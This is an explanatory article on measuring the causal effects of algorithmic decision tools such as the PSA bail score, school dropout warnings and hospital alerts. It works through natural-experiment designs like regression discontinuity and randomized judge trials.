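# Measuring the real-world effects of decision-making AI with natural experiments

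## Why a tool's accuracy does not tell us its effects

Courts, hospitals, schools, welfare offices and lenders use algorithms to help make decisions about people. Most of these tools produce a risk score, a number that predicts how likely an outcome is, and a human then makes the decision. To find out what a tool changed, researchers often rely on natural experiments, in which events they don't control expose some cases to the tool but not other, similar cases. For example, a court may start using a score on a particular date, or a school may flag only students whose scores pass a cutoff. Many of the tools studied so far are simple points scores from before 2025, so the findings may not apply to today's AI models.

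### One bail decision, step by step

In late August 2017, an 18-year-old with no criminal record appeared before Judge Jimmy Jackson Jr. in Cleveland. Police had arrested him at a traffic stop with a small bag of cocaine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence plays budding role in courtroom bail decisions* (2018), he was missing two days of classes while in jail and could have been expelled for missing two more. Cleveland Municipal Court had just begun using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that predicts how people will behave if a court releases them before trial, and Jackson was the first judge there to use it.

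The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. Each fact carries points, which anyone can add up from the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Being 22 or younger adds two points towards the score for a new arrest, and a total of two points converts to a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Someone with no convictions, pending charges or missed hearings has zero points towards the score for failing to appear in court, which converts to a 1 on the same scale. Jackson saw these two scores on the file.

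Each court system has to write its own table matching scores to release conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains, so two counties can make different recommendations from the same scores. In this case the recommendation was release with low bail. Jackson instead chose a personal bond, which let the young man go home on a promise to return, and he was in class the next day. The outcomes the PSA predicts, a missed hearing or a new arrest, could only come later.

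A tool turns data into a score and a recommendation, which can affect the outcome only by changing someone's decision. Even a reasonable score may therefore have no effect. For example, if a tool recommends sending home a teenager with a clean record, it changes nothing if the decision-maker would have done so anyway.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them unseen

Let Y stand for the outcome of interest: say, 1 if a defendant misses a court date and 0 if not. Every case has two potential outcomes, one for the world in which the judge has the tool and one for the world in which the judge does not. The effect of the tool on that case is the difference between them:

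Y(with tool) − Y(without tool)

A value of −1 means that the tool prevented a missed court date, +1 means that it caused one, and 0 means that it made no difference, whether or not the person turned up. Nobody can compute this value for the Cleveland defendant, because Jackson decided his case only once, with the scores in front of him. The other outcome, called the counterfactual, is never observed in any case, so a study can only hope to estimate the average difference over many cases. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) build their account of decision tools on this framework in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

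A tool's average effect depends heavily on how the judge responds to it. Suppose that an outcome depends only on the decision and not on how the judge arrived at it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) identifies this assumption as central to recent work on the problem. Under this assumption, a tool can affect outcomes only in the cases where it changes the decision. If it changes one decision in 20, and each change lowers the chance of a missed court date by 20 percentage points, the average effect is a reduction of one percentage point. Calculating this effect requires knowing how often the tool changes decisions and how much those changes affect outcomes. The tool's accuracy may help explain why the changed decisions were good ones, but it doesn't measure either quantity.

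### Accurate tools that people ignore, and accurate tools that do harm

A common measure of a tool's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. In their review of AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which is real but modest predictive power. They distinguish this accuracy from whether a tool predicts better than a judge and whether judges decide better once they have it. High accuracy guarantees neither. In the one randomized field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, access to the PSA produced no significant change in judges' error rates.

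A good tool can have no effect simply because people disregard it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scores middle-school students in public schools on their chance of graduating on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined almost a decade of those scores in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The tool sorted students well, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, against 70% of the high-risk group. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating by about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be worthwhile or zero. Around two-thirds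 of schools logged in regularly, and frequency of use did not seem to explain the weak result. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and money to do much for the students it flagged.

People can also follow an accurate tool and make things worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because the side effects are hard on them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain little and turns away the ones who would have benefited.

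A model's accuracy can improve while patients do worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Half of a hospital's patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group are alive at six months. It then follows the model and stops treating the fast group, whose survival drops to 30%. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. But the gap in survival between the groups doubles, which raises the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from about 0.60 to 0.70, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the rollout had gone well.

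A useful tool can also come to look inaccurate. If doctors give effective drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the predictions then look too high. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model whose predicted probabilities match reality both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions, because patients' outcomes did not change.

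The radiotherapy example illustrates the difference between risk and benefit. A risk score ranks people by what is likely to happen to them, but a decision-maker with limited help to give may want to rank them by how much the help would change their outcomes. The two rankings sometimes agree. Liu and colleagues discuss supervised release, in which courts let defendants go home under conditions such as electronic monitoring or required appointments. Courts often use risk scores to choose who gets these conditions. Closer surveillance can itself lead to more recorded violations, so the defendants with the highest scores are not necessarily the ones supervision helps.

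### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing cases in which judges used the tool with cases in which they did not can also mislead us about its effects. Suppose judges in a county release 2,000 defendants and can choose whether to look at each defendant's risk score. They mostly look when a case is hard. Looking at the score cuts missed court dates from 10% to 5% in easy cases and from 40% to 30% in hard ones, perhaps because it prompts judges to order a reminder call before the hearing.

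| | Easy cases: missed court | Hard cases: missed court | All cases: missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used the score | 10 of 200 (5%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Judge did not use it | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The score lowers the rate of missed court dates in both kinds of case, but the last column alone makes it appear to raise the rate by nine percentage points. If the judges had decided the first thousand cases without the score, 34% of those defendants would have missed court (20 of the 200 easy cases and 320 of the 800 hard ones) instead of 25%, so the true effect for them is a fall of nine points. The naive comparison hides that fall because the two groups' rates would have differed by 18 points (34% against 16%) even if no judge had seen a score.

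The difficulty of the case is a confounder, meaning that it influences both who gets the tool and how things turn out. In this example, the table records which cases were hard, so we can correct for difficulty by comparing similar cases. Real court files are less complete. A judge may react to a defendant's manner or to something a relative says in the courtroom, and the dataset includes neither. Statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

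Comparing the same court before and after it adopts a tool avoids the problem of judges picking their cases, but the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over time. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening*, give the example of an organisation whose results were already improving when it introduced a tool. Its average result is higher afterwards than before, but lower than if the earlier trend had continued, so the tool may have done damage. The effects of pretrial scores are especially hard to isolate, because courts often adopted them alongside wider reforms of bail and prosecution.

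### Outcomes that appear only for some people

A court learns whether a defendant is arrested again before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. For defendants kept in jail, the data don't show what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that a human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. If the algorithm would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. But it had no such records for applicants whom the algorithm would have approved and an officer had turned down. A lender hoping to widen access to credit would care most about those applicants.

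Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Suppose 100 people have identical scores, a judge releases 80 of them, and police rearrest eight of the 80. If the other 20 would have behaved the same way, the rearrest rate for the whole group would be 10%. But the judge had some reason for jailing those 20. If it was a good reason that the file does not mention, many of them might have gone on to offend. If it was irrelevant, perhaps few would have. The rate for the full group could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 would have been rearrested, to 28%, if all of them would have been.

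Narrowing that range requires assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) assumes limits on how far the unseen group can differ from the seen one, then calculates the remaining range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs assumptions to reach a single answer, including that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing.

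Selective labels are less of a problem when comparing judges who have a tool with judges who don't, provided that cases are assigned at random. D'Amour explains a result of this kind by Ben-Michael and colleagues, and simple arithmetic shows why it works. Suppose there are two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Judges without the tool release 700, of whom 70 are rearrested and 630 are not. Judges with the tool release 800, of whom 70 are rearrested and 730 are not. Because assignment was random, both groups started with about the same number of people who would not be rearrested if released. The judges with the tool must therefore have jailed about 100 fewer of these people, even though nobody knows how many of them were jailed in either group.

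### Where a fair comparison can come from

The arithmetic above is valid only if chance, or something close to it, decides who gets the tool. Researchers can arrange that with a randomized trial. Otherwise, they have to find a natural experiment. Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), written for the economics prize awarded to David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, describes natural experiments as real-life situations that resemble randomized ones. It notes that they occur often, for example where a policy changes in one region or a programme has an admission cutoff. Most studies of decision tools use one of three designs.

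**Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A student who barely lands in the high-risk group should differ little from one who barely misses it, so the design treats their placement as effectively random. Perdomo and colleagues used this design for their estimate in Wisconsin.

**Difference-in-differences** compares how outcomes change over the same period in a group that gets the tool and a group that does not. The groups may start at different levels, but the design treats the timing of the tool's arrival as good as random relative to other influences on the trend. It therefore assumes that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. David Card and Alan Krueger used this design to compare fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not.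 They found no effect on employment.

**Judge randomization** uses courts that assign cases more or less at random to judges who differ in strictness or skill. If the assignment is as good as random, different judges' defendants should be similar on average, including in ways that no file records. Lenient judges also release some people whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can observe some of the outcomes that jailing would have hidden and study whether some judges are better than others at overriding a tool.

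## Choosing the effect to measure and finding a usable comparison

Each of these designs compares cases that received some treatment with similar cases that did not. Before looking for a cutoff or a start date, a researcher has to decide what the treatment is, what the other cases received instead, which outcome to measure and whose outcomes to average. The answers can differ a great deal between places. For example, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in one Wisconsin county and more lenient than the judges' decisions in four Utah counties.

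### What counts as the treatment

A court that adopts a risk score usually trains staff, shows judges the score and prints a recommended action next to it, all at the same time. Later it may move the cutoff at which the recommendation changes, or replace the model behind the score. Each of these changes is a possible treatment and can have a different effect.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes four settings, from least to most reliant on an algorithm: people decide without one; they see its prediction; they see its prediction and a recommendation; or a rule based on the algorithm decides. Research showing that algorithms outperform judges compares the first setting with the last. Most field studies instead compare people who have no algorithm with people who have one and may ignore it. Albright's own study, of bail judges in Kentucky, compares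 a prediction alone with a prediction plus a recommendation, and finds that adding the recommendation changes decisions. Each comparison answers a different question, so a court can't use the result of one to settle another, even though people tend to describe them all as research on "the algorithm".

Each court writes its own rule for turning scores into recommendations, and that rule can also be the treatment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule for the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The rule recommended a signature bond, a promise to return with no money down, if both six-point scores were 4 or lower and a separate flag for violent crime was off. It recommended large cash bail if either score was 6 or the flag was on, and small cash bail otherwise. Lowering the first cutoff from 4 to 3 would give many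 defendants a harsher recommendation without changing any predictions.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human with the tool, and the tool alone. A court deciding whether to show judges a score should compare judges who have it with judges who don't, and needs to consider the tool alone only if someone proposes to let it decide.

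The benchmark for comparing judges' decisions with and without a tool is the randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only if the number was even. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers on both sides had access to the PSA whenever the judge did. The treatment therefore included any arguments the lawyers based on it.

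The interim analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give these counts:

| Judge's decision | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| PSA hidden: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| PSA hidden: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| PSA shown: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
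| PSA shown: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the PSA was hidden and in 76% when it was visible, so the judge would have made most of the matching decisions without seeing it. About a quarter of defendants in each group got cash bail, and showing the PSA changed which defendants got it more than it changed the total number.

A judge can err by setting cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if given a signature bond, or by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total.

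The counts in the 2020 draft by Imai and colleagues, which differ slightly from the published data, allow a rough check on the precision of that result. Signature bonds followed by a new crime made up 22.4% of cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it, while signature bonds with no new crime made up 52.4% and 53.1%. Because cases were assigned to the two groups at random, the 0.7-point increase in the second category implies an equal decrease in unnecessary cash bail. The estimated total error rate was therefore 1.7 points lower with the PSA, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 5 or 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the details of each case and call their estimates relatively precise, but I would not read the interim result as proof that the PSA made no difference to errors.

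The full trial supports the same conclusion. Danser and colleagues report modest but significant changes in decisions. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, showing the PSA cut the share who received signature bonds from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

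Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the PSA separated risky from safe defendants poorly in this county, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. The weak effect of bail could explain the result on its own. If 13% of decisions change to cash bail and 5% of those defendants respond to it, new crime falls by only 0.65 percentage points, which a trial of this size would probably not detect.

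### What the trial can identify and what it can only bound

Random assignment lets Ben-Michael and colleagues identify the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), leaving only sampling error. The comparison would be invalid if a judge told a defendant about a high score and this directly changed the defendant's behaviour.

The tool alone is harder to assess, because the PSA never decided a case by itself. In the first two rows of the table, the judge and the PSA agreed in 659 cases, so replacing one with the other would change nothing there. In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, and court records show what those people did next. In the remaining 89 cases the judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature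 bond.

If 120 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have meant unnecessary cash bail for all 120. At best, it would have avoided unnecessary bail for all 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail. That leaves at least 31 more cases of unnecessary bail under the PSA than under the judge, whatever the missing outcomes were.

Among the 195 cases, the PSA would have avoided the judge's 75 mistakes but still made 45 more errors than the judge. The 89 unknown cases could shift that gap by up to 89 in either direction, so in total the PSA might make anywhere from 44 fewer errors than the judge to 134 more. The range narrows when the judge sets cash bail against the PSA's advice less often. This happened only 70 times when the judge was shown the PSA. Because the two groups are alike, Ben-Michael and colleagues can use each one to narrow the range for the other.

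Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, but the comparison of total errors was inconclusive for the sample as a whole. The method works for any rule that a researcher can apply to the same files. They also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and found that following it would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail, though they tested just this one older model with one prompt.

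### Which outcome, and for whom

A total error rate treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the weight vary:

loss = share wrongly given a signature bond + *w* × share wrongly given cash bail

With new crime as the outcome, the results favour the judge over the PSA alone when *w* is at least 1.78, meaning that an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime. At lower weights the results are inconclusive, and they don't favour the PSA at any tested weight from 0.01 to 100.

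This measure also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three groups: people whom cash bail would stop from offending, people who would behave the same way under either decision, and people who would offend only if given cash bail. If the aim is to prevent crime, a court has a reason to set cash bail only for the first group.

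They apply the idea to a later randomized trial of the PSA, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Without the PSA, judges set cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. With the PSA, they set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 46.1%. In Dane County, the share without the PSA was only 9.4%, so the tool had far more room to make judges lenient in Utah. The more harmful a court considers cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing Utah's judges the PSA.

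The analysis works only if the researchers saw everything that influenced the judge. That would be unrealistic in most courtrooms, but Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

When people are free to ignore a tool, giving them access to it and having them use it are different treatments. Researchers call the effect of access the intention-to-treat effect. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both access and use at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents with access used it in 28.7% of their chats on an average day, and 17.9% of them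 never used it.

Newer and lower-rated agents used the assistant more, so comparing users with non-users would mislead here too. The random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose that using the assistant changes an outcome by *b* on average, and that access matters only because it leads to use. If access raises the share of chats with the assistant from *u*₀ to *u*₁, the average outcome changes by *b* × (*u*₁ − *u*₀). Rearranging gives:

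effect of use = effect of access ÷ (usage with access − usage without access)

At Alibaba, agents without access could not use the assistant, so *u*₀ was zero. The effect on ratings was 0.042 for access and about 0.18 for use, which is roughly four times as large. Dividing the first by the second implies a usage difference of about 0.23.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
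| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

The division is valid only if access has no effect on people who don't use the tool and doesn't make anyone use it less. Ni and colleagues checked the first condition by looking at agents who had access but never used the assistant, and found no significant effects on them. The division is harder to apply in courts, because a judge who reads a score, rejects the recommendation and sets a different amount of bail has still used the tool. Dividing by the share of recommendations that judges follow would therefore give the wrong answer.

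A manager deciding whether to offer the assistant needs the effect of access. The effect of use is local, meaning it applies only to chats in which access led agents to use the assistant, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the company forced everyone to use it. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents but lowered them by 0.28 among the top fifth, whose customers also came back more often with the same problem. Some agents land in the top fifth because of a lucky month, and their ratings would fall anyway, so the right comparison is with agents in the same fifth who had no access.

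### How a trial can change the judge

In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA score in only half of the cases. The usual analysis assumes that each decision depends on whether that case came with a score, not on how many earlier cases did. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption. A judge who wants to be consistent might disregard a score that appears only half the time but rely on one that comes with every case.

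This could distort a result. Suppose that in 30% of cases a tool recommends cash bail and the judge would not have set it, and that the two agree in the rest. When they disagree, the judge follows the tool with a probability of 0.2, plus 0.4 times the share of past cases that came with a score. In a trial that shows half the scores, this probability is 0.4, so showing a score changes 12% of decisions. After full adoption it is 0.6, and the tool changes 18%. The trial therefore understates the effect of adoption by a third.

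A trial that shows judges only half of the high-risk warnings can also overstate the effect, because judges may be able to act on only so many and may respond less as the number grows. They may also lose trust in a tool as they see it make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones in Dane County and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share with a PSA at half, so it can't detect a habit among judges that depends on that share. In their simulations with the Dane County data, distributing the PSA differently among simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women, a small group in the data, and very little for white men. The simulated judges follow rules that Raji and Liu wrote, so the results are evidence of how large the problem could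 be, but real judges may behave differently.

One remedy is to give some judges the tool in every case and others in none. That takes many judges, because two judges may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Another check is possible when a judge's exposure to the tool changes. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. If the judge then began to agree with visible recommendations more often, that would support Raji and Liu's concern. The period available for this comparison is short because the pandemic disrupted American courts from March 2020.

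### A checklist for finding usable variation

After settling on the treatment, comparison and outcome, researchers need to find a natural experiment. Either a policy or an administrative mistake can provide one. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used miscalculated sentencing guidelines to show that recommendations affected sentences even when they were too high or too low by accident.

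Since a tool affects outcomes mainly by changing decisions, it helps to count first how many decisions each candidate event changed.

| Source of variation | What to look for | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | A score at which the label or recommendation changes | Staff can nudge scores across the line, or another rule uses the same cutoff |
| Start dates | The day a tool, recommendation or new model went live | Other reforms began at the same time |
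| Staged rollouts | Offices or teams that got the tool at different times | Managers chose the early ones because they were doing unusually well or badly |
| Rota assignment | Cases that reach decision-makers by turn or by case number | Staff or lawyers can swap cases |
| Errors | Wrong scores that people acted on before anyone noticed | Mistakes are more common in unusual cases |
| Outages | Periods when the tool was down but work continued | People postponed the cases for which they wanted the tool |

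## Comparing cases just above and just below a score cutoff

In regression discontinuity, the design for cutoffs, the researcher plots the outcome against the score, fits a line to the cases on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The method also works with other sharp thresholds, such as a minimum age for using a chatbot. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) uses the date on which a Texas county adopted a risk score as its cutoff.

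### Measuring the jump

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System attached a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly everyone, to each student's estimated probability of graduating on time. It labeled a student high risk if the estimate plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if the estimate minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The high-risk cutoff was therefore about 0.755. Officials had picked 0.785 to balance the number of students in each group, so there is no reason to expect students' prospects to change suddenly at the high-risk cutoff. Yet the state advised schools to help a student at 0.754 sooner than one at 0.756.

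In a sharp design, every case on one side of the cutoff gets the treatment and no case on the other side does. If *S* is the score, *c* the cutoff and *Y* the outcome, then:

effect at the cutoff = average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from the treated side − average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from the untreated side

Few cases lie exactly at the cutoff, so researchers estimate both averages by fitting lines to the cases nearby:

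*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *gD*(*S* − *c*) + error

Here *D* is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. The untreated line has slope *b*, the treated line has slope *b* + *g*, and *τ* is the gap between them at the cutoff.

The slopes matter because outcomes usually vary with the score anyway. In Wisconsin, 83% of moderate-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. Comparing the two groups directly would make the high-risk label look very harmful. Perdomo and colleagues fitted the lines only to students within 0.01 of the cutoff and estimated that the high-risk label produced a gain of 4.8 percentage points before rounding. By the same method, moving from low to moderate risk appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

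The state had scores and graduation records for about 215,000 students, but these two estimates use only 1,888 and 2,746 of them. The interval for the high-risk label is about 14 points wide, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. Perdomo and colleagues note that graduation rates at Wisconsin schools in the 35th and 85th percentiles differ by five points. Even if the label had helped students as much as moving to a far better school, the study would probably not have detected the effect.

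### When the cutoff only makes treatment more likely

Most decision tools give advice, so some people past the cutoff go without treatment and some people short of it get treatment anyway. Researchers call this a fuzzy design and divide one jump by another:

effect of treatment = jump in the outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share treated at the cutoff

Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a patient's score passes a cutoff. Doctors treat 20% of patients just below the cutoff and 70% of those just above it, and the rate of bad outcomes is 30% just below and 25% just above. Dividing the 5-point drop in bad outcomes by the 0.5 increase in the share treated gives the effect of treatment, a reduction of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, the alert leads doctors to treat 500 more and prevents 50 bad outcomes, or one for every ten extra patients treated.

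The same division converted the effect of access into the effect of use at Alibaba, and it requires the same conditions here. If the alert also prompts nurses to check on patients more often, those checks may have prevented some of the 50 bad outcomes, in which case the division would overstate the treatment's effect. The result applies only to the half of patients whose treatment depended on the alert, not to the 20% whom doctors would have treated anyway or the 30% whom they left untreated despite the alert.

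The calculation also requires a record of who got treatment. Wisconsin had no systematic data on what schools did with the warnings, according to Liu and colleagues, so nobody can calculate the effect of tutoring or counselling from the effect of the label. If the label raised the share of students getting extra help by 50 percentage points, a gain of 4.8 points would mean the help itself produced a gain of about 10 points. If it raised the share by only 10 percentage points, the help would have to produce a gain of 48 points, which is hard to believe.

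### Deleting comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses a much larger sample of 412 million public Facebook comments, posted by 1.3 million American adults between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score passed one cutoff, the software hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher cutoff, the software deleted the comment and warned its author.

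The design is fuzzy because user reports could get a low-scoring comment deleted, and other systems could prevent a high-scoring one from being deleted. For each thread and each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found the first comment with a score near a cutoff and then counted what happened next. In the table, a violation is a comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome after the comment | Average just below the deletion cutoff | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
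|---|---|---|
| Further comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Further violations in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| First-time offender's comments and posts, next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offender's violations, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

In short threads, those with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting a comment reduced later violations by about 0.88 even excluding the original author's, so it seems to have affected how other people behaved. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect anywhere.

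Violations fell partly because people commented less. As a rough calculation, 1.5 violations in 27.7 comments is a rate of 5.4%, and subtracting the estimated effects leaves about 0.55 in 14.5, or 3.8%. The rate fell somewhat, but proportionally much less than the number of violations.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence for deterrence is good, since first-time offenders still had 0.19 fewer violations over 28 days. The conclusion about commenting is less certain. The estimated loss over 28 days was two comments, but the interval runs from ten fewer to six more, so users may never have made up for the comments lost in the first week. The data also count only the violations Facebook catches, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the software missed would appear to have stopped breaking the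 rules.

### Choosing how far from the cutoff to look

The bandwidth is how far a case's score can be from the cutoff and still be included in the analysis. With a narrow bandwidth, the people compared are very similar, but there are few of them. Widening it adds data, but a straight line may no longer describe how the outcome changes with the score, and the resulting error can be mistaken for a jump at the cutoff. In Wisconsin, the moderate-risk band was only about 0.06 wide, so a much wider bandwidth would have reached the next cutoff.

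Many researchers compromise by giving closer cases more weight:

weight = 1 − |*S* − *c*| ÷ *h*

With a bandwidth *h* of 7, a case one point from the cutoff gets a weight of 6/7 and a case six points away gets 1/7. Standard software can choose *h* by trading off the two kinds of error. Results at several bandwidths are still worth seeing, because an effect that appears at only one may be due to chance.

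In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) had to make this choice with far fewer cases than Facebook had. Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, their nurse and doctor got an alert telling them to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps. Between January 2021 and November 2022, the hospital introduced the alert in four general medical units, which admitted 9,938 patients in the study period.

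The main outcome was an escalation, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Among 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65, the alert reduced the chance of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The software had proposed a bandwidth of 6.09, which gave a reduction of 11.9 points, but Gallo and colleagues suspected that one odd data point had influenced it, so they used 7. The estimate favoured the alert at every bandwidth they tried, but the interval included zero at bandwidths above nine points.

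I think the alert probably reduced escalations, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain, and it isn't clear how much healthier the patients were. Staff decide whether to call the rapid response team or move someone to intensive care, and a team that has just met about a patient may feel less need to call for help, even if the patient is no better. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was a reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase, which is too wide to show whether the alert reduced deaths.

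The treatment combined the score, the alert and the meeting. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that the one used here, the Epic index, predicted deterioration less well than NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out without a computer. If Gallo and colleagues are right, even a mediocre prediction can be useful when it prompts a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. The same meeting might achieve more with a better score, but their study can't test that.

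### Checking that the two sides are alike

The comparison is unreliable if people can influence which side of the cutoff a case falls on. Suppose a nurse who is worried about a patient can retake a blood pressure reading until the score reaches the cutoff of 65. The group just above the cutoff then contains extra patients who worried nurses, and it could do worse even if the alert helped.

The standard test for manipulation, the McCrary test, checks whether the number of cases changes suddenly at the cutoff. If 100 patients would naturally score in a narrow band on each side and nurses push 30 from just below the cutoff to just above it, the counts become 70 and 130. The test can miss manipulation that moves equal numbers in both directions. Neither Gallo and colleagues nor Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found signs of bunching. Manipulation would also be difficult in both settings, because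 few nurses could steer a score with 31 inputs and Facebook users don't know what score a comment will get.

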